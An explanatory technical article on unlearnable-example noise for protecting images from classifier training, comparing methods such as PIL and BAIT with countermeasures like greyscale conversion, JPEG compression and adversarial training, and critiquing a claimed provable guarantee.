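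Now the publisher shifts the pattern so that $v$ is +1 in every cat photo and −1 in every dog photo. Both weights start at zero. With the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the first step sets $a$ to 0.3 and $b$ to 0.5, because the pattern matches the label more often than the ears do. From then on the prediction depends only on $v$, since $b$ is larger than $a$. The classifier gets every training photo right but only half of new photos, where $v$ is random again. More training doesn't help, because the second step takes $a$ to 0.46 and $b$ to 0.84, and the gap keeps growing.

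The pattern can be strong without being visible because it is spread over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If each value is added to or subtracted from a total, shifting every value by 8/255 in the right direction changes the total by about 96, while changing a single value can shift it by at most 1.

To test whether networks learn the noise, Liu and colleagues took noise from one training image and added it to a clean test image. Networks trained on their own noise gave the label that belonged to the noise 96% of the time. But the figure was only about 18% for one later variant of error-minimising noise, so networks don't always learn a pattern that works on any picture.

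Unlearnable noise doesn't have to be linearly separable either. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes autoregressive noise, which a simple formula generates from neighbouring pixels, as not linearly separable. This noise still held accuracy to 17.57% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that unlearnable noise makes the whole network behave more like a linear one. Their evidence is that networks trained on data with this noise lose more accuracy under a one-step evasion attack. That evidence is indirect, since a network can be fragile for other reasons.

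If linear classifiers can predict labels from the noise, they may also be able to generate it. Liu and colleagues' method, PIL, trains a single linear classifier and uses it to compute the perturbations. The classifier should predict the label from the perturbation alone, and should assign equal probability to every class once the perturbation has been subtracted from the image, which is the version the publisher posts. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise and about 40,000 for adversarial poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.77% accuracy, down from 92.11% with clean training images.

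### When some of the data is clean

If the publisher in the example can alter only half the photos, the pattern matches the label in all of those and, by chance, in half of the rest, for a total of 75%. The ears match the label in 80% of the photos, so the classifier learns to use the ears instead and its accuracy returns to 80%.

Real networks recover even more easily. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the images altered, and then on only the unaltered images.

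| Share altered | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Even when 80% of the images were altered, the network did slightly better than if the trainer had thrown the altered images away. Adversarial poisons gave similar results. When 10% of the data was clean, adding the poisoned images to the clean ones raised accuracy from 82.30% to 85.34%.

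Liu and colleagues offer an explanation. Let $\alpha$ be the altered share of the data, and let $g_c$ and $g_u$ be the average gradients of the clean and the altered images. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean images by about

$$-\eta\,g_c\cdot\big[\alpha\,g_u+(1-\alpha)\,g_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, $g_c\cdot g_u$ is zero and this becomes $-\eta(1-\alpha)\|g_c\|^2$. The altered images then slow down learning from the clean ones but can't reverse it. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, each step makes a fifth of the usual progress, so a trainer can compensate by taking more steps. This result depends on the gradients being at right angles, which Liu and colleagues assume at every step and support with measurements.

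Whether this counts as failure depends on what the publisher wanted. Someone who only wants their pictures to contribute nothing to training nearly succeeds. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding 45,000 altered images helped a network less than adding 5,000 clean ones. Someone who wants the model not to recognise them has to alter essentially every photo the trainer will find, as with cloaks. A company that wants to ruin a competitor's classifier will fail if the competitor has another source of pictures.

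### Greyscale, compression and stronger training

The publisher's other problem is that simple processing may destroy noise this faint, and the trainer can choose the processing after the images are online. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images processed in different ways. The robust noise in the table comes from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022).

| Training images | Ordinary cropping and flipping | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 50 | JPEG, quality 10 |
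|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5% | 88.8% | 87.9% | 83.9% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.8% | 89.2% | 55.1% | 80.9% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.2% | 69.4% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial poisons | 19.1% | 19.4% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| PIL | 12.9% | 17.0% | 50.9% | 76.7% |

Converting images to greyscale completely removes the effect of error-minimising noise and lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than three percentage points. It doesn't work against adversarial poisons, but strong JPEG compression removes nearly all of their effect. A trainer who doesn't know which noise a publisher used can try both, because a small set of clean test images is enough to check which one works.

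Adversarial training is slower but works against nearly all of these poisons. Fowl and colleagues found that it brought accuracy on their poisons back up to 83.01%, while mixing or blurring images left it below 16%. Error-minimising noise fails because it lowers the loss only for the exact image the publisher posted. If the trainer perturbs that image again to raise the loss, the model can learn from it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* therefore adds a third level to the optimisation, so that the noise keeps the loss low even after the trainer's worst perturbation. Computing this noise took about 15 hours in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and mild compression undoes it, as the table shows.

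Fowl and colleagues point out that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91%, even on clean data. Liu and colleagues regard such a loss as a practical victory for the publisher. On CIFAR-10 the publisher gains little. With adversarial training at 4/255, networks reached 83.36% on PIL's images and 86.41% on clean ones.

A third approach is to distort the training images until the shortcut stops working. UEraser, from 2023, applies three strong augmentations and, early in training, keeps the distorted copy of each image with the highest loss. In October 2026, Dang and colleagues tried to find the distortions automatically. They train a surrogate on the protected images so that it relies on the shortcut, which means a transformation that raises the surrogate's loss has probably damaged the shortcut. They then use gradients to find combinations of up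 to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, that raise this loss most without changing the picture too much.

The search restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 80.0% on error-minimising noise, compared with 77.29% for a random choice from the same operations and 83.88% for UEraser's fixed choice. The search had no advantage over random choice on ResNet-50 (83.09% against 83.21%), so there is little evidence here that gradients help.

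The method did worse on noise it hadn't been tuned for. On autoregressive noise it reached only 22.10% accuracy, against 48.01% for random choice and 89.36% for UEraser. Tuning it to another type, NTGA, raised accuracy on that type from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the tuning carries over when two kinds of noise are similarly separable, and cite the method's success on adversarial poisons. But the paper gives the same two figures for those poisons as for error-minimising noise, 80.0% and 77.29%, which may be a copying error. UEraser's result is probably more useful to someone training a model, since one fixed recipe restored accuracy to between 84% and 90% on all six kinds of noise.

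### Networks that already know what a cat looks like

All of these networks started from random weights, but many trainers start from a pretrained network. In the cat and dog example, this amounts to starting with $a$ at 1.39, the value that training on clean photos would eventually reach. The pattern then needs six steps instead of one to overtake the ears, and a trainer who fine-tunes briefly may stop before that happens.

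*When Priors Backfire* (2026) measured how much pretraining weakens this protection. Li, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images. With error-minimising noise, the network reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% for one trained from scratch. With the robust version of the noise it reached 74.46%, and clean images gave 84.10%. The protection gradually returned when they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time.

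Their answer is a method called BAIT, which uses one noise pattern per class:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^i+\delta^j,\theta),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^i+\delta^i,\theta),\,y^i\big)$$

Here $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, and $\delta^j$ is the pattern for a different class $j$. The right-hand side is the trainer's fine-tuning on images that carry the pattern for their own class, such as dog images with the dog pattern. The left-hand side requires the fine-tuned network to classify a cat image as a dog when the dog pattern is added. A pattern that only reinforces the correct class would fail this test, because the pattern has to override the content of the image. The publisher starts with the wrong classes that the network rates most likely and works toward the least likely.

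BAIT limited the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% test accuracy. The older methods were less effective even with a pretrained surrogate; error-minimising noise, for example, left accuracy at 59.84%. In a harder test, which applied noise computed on CIFAR-10 to 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 24.22% with BAIT and 37.72% with the best older method.

JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy on BAIT's images only to 27.48%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images with the same compression. The averaging attack described above is also a natural one to try on BAIT, because BAIT relies on one pattern per class. The fine-tuning was rather weak, since it reached only 84.10% on clean images, about ten points below Huang and colleagues' networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues found that vision transformers, which are newer pretrained networks, generally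 resisted unlearnable noise better, so BAIT may protect data less well against a well-equipped trainer than these figures suggest.

### What "provably unlearnable" guarantees

Every method so far rests on experiments, and each has met a countermeasure. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, wanted a guarantee. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed protective perturbations.) They start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given source of data:

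$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

If 70% of the images that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all images. No training method can get below it, so raising it is an attractive way to make published data useless for training.

Nobody knows $p(c\mid x)$ for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. For each image, they take a vote among the labels of the other images, weighted by those images' similarity to it in the features of a ResNet-18. The publisher then perturbs the images, by at most 8/255, to raise the estimated error.

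They prove that if the steps are small enough, the estimated Bayes error after the perturbation is at least as high as before. A corollary extends this to datasets in which some images must stay unaltered. They also prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows.

This guarantee is much weaker than the title suggests, because "at least as high" can be true even if there is no increase. The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the size of the gradient, while the lemma it uses requires a bound on how quickly the gradient changes.

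The second theorem is of little use for images. Its error bound contains a term proportional to $1/(\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2})$, where $n$ is the number of images, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and only 100 dimensions, $\sigma^{d/2}$ is about $10^{-15}$, so the term becomes small only with about $10^{30}$ images. The perturbed photographs also look like cats and dogs to a person, so their true Bayes error can hardly have risen much. The estimate rose because the classes now overlap in one network's features, and another network may still separate them.

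Most importantly, the Bayes error of the altered data limits accuracy only on altered data, while the publisher cares about accuracy on ordinary photos, which can be very different. If somebody mislabels a random 20% of a dataset, no classifier can predict more than 80% of its labels, but one that learns the majority label for each kind of picture can still classify every clean image correctly. Neither theorem puts an upper limit on test accuracy for clean images.

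In the experiments, altering the images raised the estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A ResNet-18 trained only on altered images reached 28.12% accuracy, which is worse protection than older methods give. But when half of the images were altered, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone. In the same test with error-minimising noise, accuracy was 92.51%. Including the new method's altered images was therefore worse than leaving them out, possibly because they act like mislabelled images, whose gradients point against the clean gradients instead of at right angles to them. Liu and colleagues had described the failure on mixed data as common to all existing methods, so this result should be tested independently. A trainer who can identify the altered images can still discard them and get the 91.16%.

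Adversarial training on the fully altered data restored accuracy to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues call this a drop of 21.5% and consider the model largely unusable, but they compare it with ordinary training on clean images. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 reached 80.59%. The settings differ, but most of the drop probably comes from the adversarial training and only about six points from the noise.
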